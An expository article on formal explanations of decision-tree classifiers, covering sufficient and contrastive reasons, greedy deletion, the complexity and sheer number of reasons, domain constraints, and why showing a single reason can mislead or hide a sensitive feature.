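# One sufficient reason or all of them: two pitfalls in explaining a classifier's decision

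## Decision trees, sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "grant" and "refuse". Formal explainability is the branch of computer science that looks for explanations of such decisions with a mathematical guarantee. Its central notion is the sufficient reason, a set of the input's features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are and contains no unnecessary features. One decision can have billions of sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) describes two pitfalls that this creates for explaining the decision. The computational pitfall is trying to produce every sufficient reason when there are too many to compute or read. The informational pitfall is giving only one, which may reveal little about the others.

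### Boolean classifiers and decision trees

A Boolean classifier is a function f that takes n yes-or-no features, x1 to xn, and returns 1 or 0. An instance is one particular input, with a 0 or a 1 for every feature, and the decision is the value f returns on it. This definition applies however the function is built. For example, *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) deals with classifiers that compute a probability and compare it with a threshold. These are still Boolean functions, because every input gets a yes or a no.

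Real data contain numbers, such as ages and incomes, as well as yes-or-no answers. Learning software turns these numbers into Boolean features by comparing them with thresholds. PyXAI's *Decision Tree Explanations*, the documentation of a software library for computing explanations, gives "x4 ≥ 0.5?" as a typical condition. This conversion can greatly increase the number of features. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) reports 12 features for the benchmark dataset *adult*, while the trees that Audemard and colleagues learned from the same dataset used 2,975 binary features on average.

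A decision tree is one way to represent a classifier. Each internal node is labelled with a feature and has two branches, one for each value of that feature, and each leaf is labelled with a class. An instance starts at the root, follows the branch that matches its feature value at each node, and receives the class of the leaf it reaches. No feature appears twice on the same path. The size of a tree T, written |T|, is its number of nodes.

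Audemard and colleagues use a toy tree that separates orchids of the genus *Cattleya* from other orchids. It has four features:

- x1: the flowers are fragrant
- x2: the plant has one or two leaves
- x3: the flowers are large
- x4: growth is sympodial (new shoots arise from the base of older ones)

The tree returns "Cattleya" exactly when x4 ∧ (x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3)) holds, that is, when the orchid is sympodial and has either fragrant flowers or both few leaves and large flowers. The root tests x1. If the flowers are not fragrant, the tree tests x2, x3 and x4 in that order and returns "not Cattleya" at the first failure. If they are fragrant, the tree still tests x2, x3 and x4, although only x4 affects the result.

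The direct reason for a classification is the set of all feature values on the path that the instance follows through the tree. For an orchid with all four features, it is {x1, x2, x3, x4}. A direct reason always guarantees the decision, because any other instance with the same values for those features follows the same path. It can be read directly off the tree, and it is much of the reason people believe that decision trees explain themselves. But it can include features that the decision doesn't need. This orchid is fragrant and sympodial, so the tree would return "Cattleya" whatever its leaves and the size of its flowers.

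Trees learned from data often have paths with superfluous features. Izza and colleagues trained trees with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI, and found at least one superfluous feature on 32% and 47% of the paths respectively, averaged over datasets. Trees optimized to be as small as possible can have the same problem. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) examined a published "optimal sparse" tree for tic-tac-toe positions and found a path of five features on which two were enough to determine the decision. They also proved that for some functions every tree has superfluous features on some path. For example, any tree that computes whether at least one of m features is 1 must have a path that tests all m features and finds a 1 only at the last. That single 1 is enough to explain the decision, so the direct reason, which includes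 all m features, is m times as long as necessary.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for an instance x is a set S of x's feature values with two properties:

1. Every instance that agrees with x on S receives the same decision as x.
2. No proper subset of S has the first property.

The orchid with all four features has two sufficient reasons, {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}. Fragrance and sympodial growth guarantee the classification whatever the other two features are, and few leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth guarantee it with or without fragrance. Neither set contains the other, so both satisfy the definition even though one is longer.

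A sufficient reason can also include the absence of a feature. If the same orchid lacked sympodial growth, the tree would return "not Cattleya", and the only sufficient reason would be x4 = 0. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. One sufficient reason for admitting him is that he passed the exam and has applied before, and the other is that he passed the exam and has work experience. Darwiche and Hirth also prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason.

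The notion has several names. Shih and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as the PI-explanation, or prime-implicant explanation. An implicant of a logical formula is a conjunction of conditions that forces the formula to be true, and it is prime if every condition is needed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same notion through abduction, the search for hypotheses that entail an observation, so much of the later literature uses the term "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth preferred "sufficient reason".

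The word "minimal" causes worse confusion. Some authors call a reason minimal if it has no superfluous feature, and others only if it has the fewest features possible. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, call the first kind "minimal" and the second "minimum", but Audemard and colleagues had used "minimal" for the second. Shih and colleagues write of the "smallest" set in their introduction, although their formal definition requires only that no feature be superfluous. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, do not require minimality in either sense, so the whole instance counts as a sufficient reason for itself.

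| Work | Term for "no superfluous feature" | Term for "fewest features" |
|---|---|---|
| Shih and colleagues | PI-explanation | shortest PI-explanation |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | subset-minimal explanation | cardinality-minimal explanation |
| Barceló and colleagues | (no separate term) | minimum sufficient reason |
| Audemard and colleagues | sufficient reason | minimal sufficient reason |
| Arenas and colleagues | minimal sufficient reason | minimum sufficient reason |

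The orchid's reason {x2, x3, x4} is thus minimal in the 2022 sense but not in the 2021 sense. Using "sufficient reason" for the 2022 sense and "shortest sufficient reason" for the 2021 sense avoids the ambiguity.

### Contrastive explanations

A sufficient reason explains why the classifier made a particular decision. A rejected applicant may care more about why it didn't make the other one. A contrastive explanation addresses this by giving a set of the instance's features whose values, if changed, would change the decision, again with no superfluous features.

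The three contrastive explanations for the orchid with all four features are {x4}, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Changing x4 alone is enough, because an orchid without sympodial growth is not a Cattleya. Losing fragrance alone is not enough, because the orchid would still be classified as a Cattleya for its few leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, so x2 or x3 has to change too. The pair {x2, x3} is not a contrastive explanation, since a fragrant, sympodial orchid remains a Cattleya even if both of those features change. The three sets all count despite their different sizes, because here as well "smallest" means only that nothing in the set is superfluous. Each set shares a feature with each of the two sufficient reasons. This is an instance of a general link that *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives from older work on inconsistent sets of constraints.

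### Finding one reason by deletion

A greedy algorithm finds one sufficient reason. It starts from a set of values that guarantees the decision, such as the whole instance or the direct reason. It then removes the features one at a time, in some order, and checks after each removal whether the remaining values still guarantee the decision. If they don't, it puts the feature back. The values left at the end form a sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues give this procedure, which needs one check per feature, for any classifier that can be translated into logical constraints.

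Here it is on the orchid, once in the order x1 to x4 and once in reverse.

| Step | Order x1, x2, x3, x4 | Order x4, x3, x2, x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove x1. {x2, x3, x4} is enough, so x1 stays out. | Remove x4. {x1, x2, x3} is not enough, so x4 goes back. |
| 2 | Remove x2. {x3, x4} is not enough, so x2 goes back. | Remove x3. {x1, x2, x4} is enough, so x3 stays out. |
| 3 | Remove x3. {x2, x4} is not enough, so x3 goes back. | Remove x2. {x1, x4} is enough, so x2 stays out. |
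| 4 | Remove x4. {x2, x3} is not enough, so x4 goes back. | Remove x1. {x4} is not enough, so x1 goes back. |
| Result | {x2, x3, x4} | {x1, x4} |

The order of deletion determines which reason results. If x1 is tested for deletion before both x2 and x3, as happens in 8 of the 24 possible orders, the result is the longer reason. The other 16 orders give the shorter one.

The starting set also affects which sufficient reasons the algorithm can find. From the whole instance, it can reach any sufficient reason by first trying to delete the features outside that reason. Those deletions all succeed, and no other feature can then be deleted. If it starts from the direct reason, it may be unable to reach some sufficient reasons. Izza and colleagues give a four-feature tree in which the instance (1, 1, 1, 1) follows a path that tests only x1 and x3. Deletion from that path can return only {x1, x3}.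 The set {x2, x3, x4} is also a sufficient reason, but the algorithm can reach it only from the whole instance.

Removing features one at a time, in a single pass, is enough. Arenas and colleagues note that if a set of values guarantees the decision, so does every larger set of the instance's values that contains it, because fixing more values leaves fewer instances to consider. So if several features can be removed together, any one of them can be removed first, and a feature that had to be put back cannot become superfluous later.

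The observation fails if the explanation only has to guarantee the decision with high probability instead of certainty. Arenas and colleagues give a three-feature tree and an instance for which the empty set already secures the decision with probability 5/8, if all completions are equally likely. However, removing any single feature from the full instance lowers the probability below 5/8. With 5/8 as the threshold, the greedy algorithm would stop at its first step and return all three features, although none was needed.

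The method is fast for trees because each check takes only one walk from the root. With k features free to vary, there are 2^k instances to consider, and checking them one by one is impractical for large k. The walk covers them all by following the instance's branch at nodes whose feature is fixed and both branches at nodes whose feature is free. If it reaches a leaf of the other class, the guarantee fails. In the first run above, the check of {x3, x4} leaves x1 and x2 free, so the walk enters the branch without fragrance and then the branch with many leaves, where it reaches a "not Cattleya" leaf.

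Such a walk visits no node more than once, so it takes at most |T| steps. Izza and colleagues therefore bound the number of steps in the whole algorithm by |T| times the number of features. Among the 12 datasets for which Audemard and colleagues report results, the one on criminal recidivism produced the largest trees, with about 13,800 nodes and 148 binary features on average. For trees of that size, the bound is roughly two million steps, which is trivial for a computer.

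### How hard the problems are

In complexity theory, an algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem unless P = NP. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy consists of the problems that would belong to NP if one could settle any NP question in a single step. The class #P consists of the counting versions of NP problems, in which the task is to find how many solutions exist rather than whether one exists.

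For a decision tree, finding one sufficient reason takes polynomial time, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard, as Barceló and colleagues proved. The greedy algorithm doesn't always find a shortest reason. For the orchid, the order x1 to x4 returned three features when two were enough. It does well in practice, though. Audemard and colleagues compared it with an exact solver, and the median length of the reasons was the same on 11 of the 12 datasets whose results they printed. On the other, the recidivism data, the median was 14 features for the greedy algorithm and 13 for the exact solver. Equal medians do not prove that each greedy reason was a shortest one, but they report that it often was.

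Ignatiev and colleagues place the search for a shortest reason at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for classifiers in general. The search involves finding a small set of feature values and checking that all instances that agree with it receive the same decision. For a tree, this check takes polynomial time, so the problem drops to NP. The same check places counting a decision's sufficient reasons in #P for trees.

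## Why all the sufficient reasons often cannot be listed

The greedy algorithm finds one sufficient reason for a decision tree's output almost instantly, but three separate obstacles can make it impractical to list them all. There may be more sufficient reasons than a computer could ever write down. Each further reason may take longer to find than the one before. Even a list that a computer produces easily may be too long for anyone to read.

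### How a small tree produces trillions of reasons

Audemard and colleagues construct a tree in which every path has the same number of tests, k, and every node tests a feature that appears nowhere else in the tree. Such a tree has 2^k − 1 features. Suppose the last test on each path leads to a positive leaf if its feature is 1 and to a negative leaf if it is 0, and consider the instance where every feature is 1. The tree classifies it as positive, and so would any subtree used as a classifier on its own.

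Let a(d) be the number of sufficient reasons for this instance in a subtree with d tests per path. A subtree with one test has a single reason, the value of the feature it tests, so a(1) = 1. In a subtree with d + 1 tests per path, there are two kinds of reason:

- A reason that contains the top feature settles which branch the instance follows. The rest of it must be a sufficient reason for the subtree on that branch, which gives a(d) possibilities.
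- A reason without the top feature has to work on both branches, so it must combine a reason for the left subtree with a reason for the right one. The subtrees share no features, so every pairing is a different reason with nothing superfluous in it. This gives a(d)² possibilities.

Hence a(d+1) = a(d)² + a(d). The sequence begins 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and the seventh term is 10,650,056,950,806. In a tree with seven tests per path, 127 features and 255 nodes, one instance therefore has more than ten trillion sufficient reasons.

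Audemard and colleagues state the result for every instance of such a tree, but it fails for some instances. Suppose a tree over three features tests x1 at the root, then x2 if x1 is 0 and x3 if x1 is 1. The instance (0, 1, 0) is positive because x2 is 1. Its only sufficient reason is {x1 = 0, x2 = 1}, although the stated bound is at least two. A reason without x1 would have to guarantee a positive result on both branches, which is impossible because x3 = 0. The pairings that make the number of reasons grow exist only where both subtrees give the instance the same class.

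The longest of the ten trillion reasons contain 64 features, one for each last test. The shortest contain seven, and there are only two of those, so listing only the shortest reasons might seem to avoid the problem.

A second construction from the same article rules this out as a general solution. The tree is shaped like a comb, with a spine of tests. At each spine test, a 1 leads to the next spine test and a 0 leads to a side test, which returns positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. The last spine test has no side test and leads directly to the two leaves. Again, each feature appears once, and the instance has a 1 for every feature.

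At each spine test before the last, a sufficient reason must contain either the spine feature, which keeps every matching instance on the spine, or the side feature, which makes the detour safe. It must also contain the last feature. Each choice is free, so with n features there are 2^((n−1)/2) sufficient reasons, all of the same length and therefore all shortest. With 21 features and 43 nodes, that is 1,024 reasons of 11 features each. Two more features double the number. (The article prints the count as 2^√(n−1), which would be about 22 here, but its proof gives the larger figure.)

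### Counts on real data

Constructions like these show what is possible but not how common it is. In 2021, Audemard and colleagues measured how many reasons occur in trees learned from 90 standard datasets. They trained ten trees per dataset using Scikit-Learn's default settings, which don't limit a tree's depth, and explained up to 100 test instances per tree. A program counted the reasons without listing them, with a time limit of 100 seconds per instance.

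| Dataset | Nodes per tree (mean) | Binary features (mean) | Sufficient reasons (median) | Shortest sufficient reasons (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 1,230 | 46 | 16 | 2 |
| contraceptive | 1,252 | 89 | 20.5 | 2 |
| recidivism | 13,829 | 148 | 10,387 | 2 |
| christine | 853 | 426 | 63,108 | 2 |
| mnist38 | 507 | 251 | 14,849,376 | 32 |
| lending loan | 2,610 | 1,131 | 459,258,918,095,775 | 3 |

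Tree size is a poor predictor of the number of sufficient reasons. The recidivism trees have five times as many nodes as the lending loan trees, but their median instance has about forty billion times fewer reasons. The number of binary features is a somewhat better predictor.

The counter ran out of time on 203 of 1,000 instances for *adult*, 150 for *bank marketing* and 336 for *bank*. Audemard and colleagues give no median for these three datasets. Every count finished on the other 87, and the median time was at most a second. They printed results for only 12 datasets, chosen from those with many instances or features, so the results in the table are probably more extreme than those for an ordinary dataset.

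The classification of one image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. A program that wrote out a million reasons per second would take between five and six days to list them, and more than 14 years to list those for the median lending loan instance.

For the recidivism data, a computer could plausibly produce the whole list, but a person could hardly use it. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of the 10,387 reasons would need about 29 hours, and would then have to remember what the reasons had in common. Audemard and colleagues conclude that a huge set of reasons "can hardly be considered as intelligible" even when the computation succeeds. The list for the compas data is easier to read, because 16 reasons of about six features each fit on a page.

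There were far fewer shortest reasons than one might expect from the comb-shaped tree. The program listed all of them for 87 of the 90 datasets. On the other three, it reached its limit of 10,000 for at most 16 out of 1,000 instances. But one *christine* instance had 4,096 shortest reasons. Contrastive explanations were also few, with at most 470 for any instance in the printed results.

### The time to find each further reason

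If a list can be exponentially long, no algorithm can always finish it in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Complexity theorists therefore also consider output-polynomial time, which means that the total running time is polynomial in the combined size of the input and the output. Incremental polynomial time is stricter. It requires an algorithm to produce the first k items in time polynomial in k and the input size, for every k. This would suit explanations well, since a user could read a few reasons and stop.

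De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, give an algorithm that lists all the prime implicants of a decision tree in incremental polynomial time. A prime implicant is an irreducible set of conditions that forces a positive result. The sufficient reasons for a given instance are the prime implicants that it satisfies. They found that listing only these seems to be harder, although the list is shorter.

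The difference shows up when an algorithm builds the list from the leaves upwards, computing each node's list from its two children's lists. A child's list of prime implicants is never longer than its parent's, so the intermediate work stays in proportion to the final answer. But a child's list of sufficient reasons for one instance can be longer than its parent's. De Colnet and Marquis give a small circuit in which a node has one sufficient reason and its child has two. An algorithm could therefore spend most of its time on lists that it later throws away. Listing all the prime implicants and keeping those that match the instance doesn't solve the problem either, because there may be vastly more prime implicants than matches.

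As evidence of this difficulty, they connect it to an old problem about hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if no element can be dropped. Given any collection of sets of features, one can build a classifier that returns 1 everywhere except on one instance per set, which has a 0 for the features in that set and a 1 for all others. A polynomial-size decision tree can represent this classifier.

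For the instance in which every feature is 1, fixing some of the features guarantees a positive result exactly if they include a feature from each set in the collection, because only then do they rule out every exception. So the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets. For the collection {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x4}, the exceptions are (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0), and the sufficient reasons are {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}, the same two as for the orchid with all four features.

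An output-polynomial algorithm for sufficient reasons would therefore also list minimal hitting sets in output-polynomial time. When de Colnet and Marquis wrote, nobody knew whether that was possible. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, 2026) proves that it is impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Under this widely used assumption, no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^o(n), where n is the number of variables. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three literals each.

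The proof by Kobayashi and colleagues, which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra originally discovered, turns a 3SAT formula into a collection of sets and a list of some of its minimal hitting sets. The list is incomplete exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The collection and the list are small enough that a polynomial-time test for completeness would solve 3SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. The difficulty is therefore in checking that the list is complete. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that their result also applies to every listing problem at least as hard as this one. A reduction by de Colnet and Marquis shows that listing the sufficient reasons of a decision tree is such a problem.

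Even so, finding each further reason need not take exponential time. For trees, one can translate the task in polynomial time into a form that suits known algorithms for hitting sets. The best of these, published by Fredman and Khachiyan in 1996, runs in time N^O(log N / log log N), where N is the combined size of input and output. The exponent grows slowly. With base-two logarithms, log N / log log N is about 4.6 when N is a million and 7.5 when N is a trillion.

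*Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (Elbassioni, 2026) proves, without relying on unproven assumptions, that Fredman and Khachiyan's two algorithms take more than polynomial time on some inputs. Elbassioni also notes that implementations run much faster than the theoretical upper bounds suggest. For trees, the number of reasons is therefore usually a more serious obstacle than the algorithms' running time.

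According to the survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), researchers have proved that the reasons of naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent given the class, can be listed with polynomial delay, meaning that the time between one reason and the next is always polynomial in the size of the input. For most other kinds of classifier, programs use a general-purpose enumeration algorithm called MARCO.

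### Whether the reasons are really so many

All these counts assume that every combination of feature values is possible, but real features often depend on each other. If a tree tests both "income ≥ 30,000" and "income ≥ 50,000", no applicant can pass the second test and fail the first. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) describes such dependence as usual for trees learned from numerical or categorical data.

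In the 2021 experiment, the *adult* trees used hundreds of tests, on average, for each of the dataset's dozen or so attributes, and the counting program treated all of these tests as independent. The program timed out on this dataset and two others. Some of the very large counts might therefore consist of reasons that are formally different but describe nearly the same set of possible people.

*Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) deals with this by leaving the classifier undefined on impossible instances. A sufficient reason then has to guarantee the decision only for the possible instances that match it, and it must still contain nothing superfluous.

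In one example, a company uses a classifier to choose graduates for interviews, based on whether they took courses in logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. One successful candidate took all of them except artificial intelligence. Without constraints on which courses students can combine, there are two sufficient reasons for inviting her: she took knowledge representation and logic, or she took knowledge representation and probability. But the university requires every student to take probability or logic, artificial intelligence requires probability, and knowledge representation requires artificial intelligence or logic. Under these rules, the classifier invites every possible student who took knowledge representation, so taking that course is the only sufficient reason.

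Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a reason of the new kind, possibly the same one. Constraints therefore never make the shortest reason longer. They can change the number of reasons in either direction, though. For a tic-tac-toe position, a single new reason replaced four old ones after the authors added the rule that a square cannot hold both an X and an O. For a patient in a study of head injuries, one reason became two:

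- The patient is in age group 1, has motor score 5 and has pupil category 1.
- The patient is in neither age group 6 nor age group 7, has motor score 5 and has pupil category 1.

The first is shorter, but the second applies to more patients, because everyone in age group 1 is outside groups 6 and 7. Gorji and Rubin see no basis for preferring either and report both.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, do choose among sufficient reasons, by comparing their coverage. The coverage of a set of feature values is the set of possible instances that match it. They accept a set as an explanation only if every possible instance that matches it gets the decision being explained, and no other such set that is also true of the instance has strictly larger coverage. By this standard, the longer explanation of the patient's prognosis is better than the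 shorter one.

Cooper and Amgoud's simplest example has two features, being a woman and being pregnant, and a classifier that returns 1 if either is true. For a pregnant woman, {woman} and {pregnant} are both ordinary sufficient reasons, and ruling out pregnant men as impossible removes neither. But {pregnant} covers only some of the women that {woman} covers, so {woman} is the only explanation that remains. Cooper and Amgoud also offer a version that keeps just one explanation when several have the same coverage.

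Comparing coverage can greatly reduce the number of reasons when a tree uses thresholds. In the comb-shaped tree with 21 features, suppose that each spine test before the last checks whether a different numerical attribute is at least 50, and its side test checks whether the same attribute is at least 30. For an instance that passes every test, each of the 1,024 reasons contains either "at least 50" or "at least 30" for each of the ten attributes, plus the last feature. Since anything that is at least 50 is also at least 30, the reason that uses "at least 30" throughout covers every instance that any of the others covers, and more, so selecting reasons by coverage leaves only this one.

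Removing impossible instances without comparing coverage can increase the number of sufficient reasons. Cooper and Amgoud consider a classifier that returns the value of its last feature, where that feature is 1 exactly if at least about half of the others are. Suppose there are 21 features, the threshold is ten of the other 20, and all features are 1. Ignoring the constraint gives one sufficient reason, the last feature. If one excludes impossible instances without comparing coverage, any ten of the other 20 features also guarantee the decision, and the number of reasons rises to 184,757. (The general count is C(n−1, k) + 1 for n features and a threshold of k, not the C(n, k) printed in the article.) Comparing coverage brings the number back to one.

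Neither article recomputes the 2021 counts, so it is unclear how much they would shrink in this way. The reduction could be large for *adult*, which has hundreds of tests per attribute. It is probably much smaller for the MNIST digits, where the trees used about 250 to 270 binary features and an image has 784 pixels, so most pixels can hardly appear at several thresholds. If the features are independent, Cooper and Amgoud's minimal explanations are exactly the ordinary sufficient reasons, so the tree with 127 independent features still has ten trillion of them.

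### What it costs to take constraints into account

Excluding impossible instances need not take much computation. Gorji and Rubin show that, for a positive decision, excluding them amounts to explaining the formula "if the constraints hold, the classifier returns 1". Existing programs can do this if they accept a representation in which one can build the formula efficiently.

For a decision tree, the walk that checks whether a set of values guarantees the decision must also determine whether any possible instance could reach each wrong-class leaf it finds. Comparing bounds is enough when the only constraints are that higher thresholds imply lower ones, but if the constraints are arbitrary logical formulas, this step can be as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable.

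Comparing coverage takes more computation. One has to show that no rival set has larger coverage, and checking a single rival can require a search through the possible instances. Cooper and Amgoud prove that, for classifiers in general, checking whether a sufficient set passes this test is complete for a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Finding an ordinary sufficient reason takes only a polynomial number of calls to a satisfiability solver. With n features, their method for finding one minimal coverage-based explanation needs n of the harder checks and 2n calls to the solver.

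They also propose a faster version that uses only a sample of instances, such as a dataset. With m instances and n features, finding such an explanation takes on the order of m²n² steps, even if the classifier is a black box. But the guarantee covers only the sample, and explanations of different decisions can contradict each other. In a sample of animals without a platypus, "it feeds its young milk" could explain why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" why an eagle is not, even though a platypus does both.

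## Why a single sufficient reason tells the reader little

Audemard and colleagues argue that showing the reader a single sufficient reason is not informative enough, although a program can find one for a decision tree's output in a fraction of a second and the full list can run to trillions. Their argument has three premises: a decision can have many sufficient reasons, those reasons can have few features in common, and a reason gives no information about the part played by the features it leaves out. Counts from real data support the first premise, at least if one treats the features as independent, but the other two need a closer look.

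### How much the reasons differ

Audemard and colleagues print two sufficient reasons for an MNIST image that has about 482 billion, and the two differ on many pixels. Two reasons picked for display are weak evidence about the rest, but in the same experiment the researchers also counted how many features occur in every reason for an instance and how many occur in at least one. The table gives the medians of these counts.

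| Dataset | Features in one reason | Features in every reason | Features in at least one reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 16 | 7 | 263 |
| lending loan | 16 | 8 | 226 |
| mnist38 | 19 | 8 | 93.5 |
| recidivism | 14 | 6 | 60 |
| compas | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| contraceptive | 11 | 8 | 25 |
| farm-ads | 20 | 16 | 73 |

For a typical *adult* instance, one reason contains about 6% of the features that occur in at least one reason. About seven of its features occur in every reason, which leaves roughly nine that can differ between two reasons. (This figure is rough because the medians in each column may come from different instances.) In the *farm-ads* data, by contrast, about 16 of a reason's 20 features occur in every other reason, so any two reasons share most of their features. The second premise is therefore true of only some decisions.

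The *adult* figures probably exaggerate the difference as well, because those trees use nearly 3,000 binary features for about a dozen attributes. "Age over 30" and "age over 32" count as separate features, although a reader learns nearly the same thing from both. This problem is much smaller for images, yet a typical reason in the *mnist38* data still contains only about a fifth of the features that occur in at least one reason.

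### What a reader can infer from one reason

The reasons for a decision can also have nothing at all in common. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, describe a lender whose rule approves a loan if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The applicant is over 20 and wants the loan for education.
- The applicant's credit score is over 700.
- The applicant's bank balance is over 50,000.

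One applicant is 30, wants the loan for education, and has a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000. She meets all three conditions, so there are three sufficient reasons to approve her: {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}. Suppose the lender shows her only {age, purpose}.

She can infer that, given her age and purpose, the rule would have approved her whatever her credit score and balance. Because a sufficient reason contains nothing superfluous, she also knows that neither her age nor her purpose alone would have guaranteed approval.

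She cannot infer that her credit score played no part, since it was enough for approval by itself. She also cannot infer that her age mattered more than her credit score. Biradar and colleagues think one could argue the opposite, because her credit score is sufficient alone and her age is not. They grant that she can infer that her age and purpose "played a big role", but even that inference is too strong, because the rule would still approve her if she were 19 and wanted to buy a car.

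Other rules could have produced the same explanation. Under each rule in the table below, {age, purpose} is a sufficient reason for approving this applicant.

| Rule for approval | All her sufficient reasons | If she were 19 | If she wanted a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 and education | {age, purpose} | refused | refused |
| Over 20, and either education or credit over 700 | {age, purpose}, {age, credit} | refused | approved |
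| The rule of Biradar and colleagues | {age, purpose}, {credit}, {balance} | approved | approved |

An applicant who sees only {age, purpose} cannot tell which of these rules the lender uses, so she cannot predict what would happen if her age or purpose changed, even though the explanation names both.

Always showing the shortest reason would still leave a choice between {credit} and {balance} in the loan example. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) give a similar case in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* for a boosted tree, a classifier that adds up numbers from several small trees and decides by the sign of the total. They trained one on a simplified version of the *adult* data to predict whether a person earns less than 50,000 dollars a year. For a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works in sales for at most 40 hours a week, the three trees contribute −0.1089,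 −0.2404 and −0.0580. The total is −0.4073, so the classifier predicts that he earns less than 50,000 dollars.

This prediction has exactly two sufficient reasons, {education, hours} and {education, marital status}. They are equally long, and Yu and colleagues find it difficult to judge which is better without a measure of each feature's importance. The guarantee can also be narrow. With education and hours fixed, the other features could raise the total as high as −0.0010, just short of changing the prediction.

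Which reason the man sees could affect what he does next. If he sees only {education, hours}, he may wrongly think that working longer would change the prediction. His education and marital status guarantee the same result whatever his hours. The contrastive explanations, which follow from the two reasons, are {education} and {hours, marital status}, so longer hours could help only if his marital status or education also changed.

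### Who chooses the reason

When a decision has several sufficient reasons, whoever explains it can choose one that omits an embarrassing feature. Suppose a lender's classifier refuses everyone who has no savings and is either new in their job or foreign-born. A foreign-born applicant has no savings and has just started a job. The two sufficient reasons for refusing her are {no savings, new job} and {no savings, foreign-born}, and the lender tells her only the first.

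That explanation is correct and includes no unnecessary feature, but it doesn't show that the classifier treats foreign-born applicants worse than others. The applicant might wait until she has been in the job for two years and then apply again, still without savings. The classifier would refuse her again, although it would accept a native-born applicant with the same job and savings.

The lender can keep a sensitive feature out of the explanation without special software. If the deletion algorithm starts from the whole instance, the lender only has to make it try deleting that feature first. If any sufficient reason omits the feature, the remaining values still guarantee the decision, so the algorithm deletes the feature. It stays only if it occurs in every sufficient reason, as education does in the boosted-tree example. Formal tests for bias therefore use the whole set of reasons.

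A program can make such a choice without anyone intending it. In the loan example of Biradar and colleagues, 4 of the 24 possible deletion orders lead to {age, purpose}, 10 lead to {credit}, and 10 lead to {balance}. If the program tests features in spreadsheet column order, that order determines which reason the applicant receives.

### When one reason is enough

One sufficient reason is enough for readers who want only a guarantee. If the successful loan applicant is worried that her bank balance will fall before she signs the contract, {age, purpose} guarantees that she would still get the loan. The refused applicant learns from {no savings, new job} that the classifier would also have refused a native-born applicant in her position. If discrimination means that she would have got the loan but for her origin, this reason rules it out in this decision, but doesn't show how the classifier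 will treat her next time.

But a guarantee covers only changes to features outside the reason. If the lender had shown {balance} instead, the applicant who was worried about her balance would have learned nothing useful, even though that reason is shorter. So someone who wants a guarantee may need only one reason, but it has to leave out the features they are worried about.

The argument also doesn't apply to a decision that has only one sufficient reason. It is unclear how common such decisions are. The medians and maximums that Audemard and colleagues report don't show how many instances had a single reason. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues looked for something similar in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least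 90% of a neural network's original confidence when the rest of the image was blank. This is a weaker condition than sufficiency, which requires the same result whatever the other patches contain.

Their most thorough search found only one such set for 79% of the images when the sets could not overlap, and for 59% when two sets could share one patch. These percentages are hard to interpret. Another table in the same article contradicts the 79%, giving two as the most common number of non-overlapping sets. The search can also miss sets, and *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) describes a tool that consistently finds more explanations than theirs. An image with only one set by this count may also have many others that overlap with it more heavily.

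Even if a decision has only one sufficient reason, the reader can't know from seeing that reason that there are no others, unless the explanation includes that fact.

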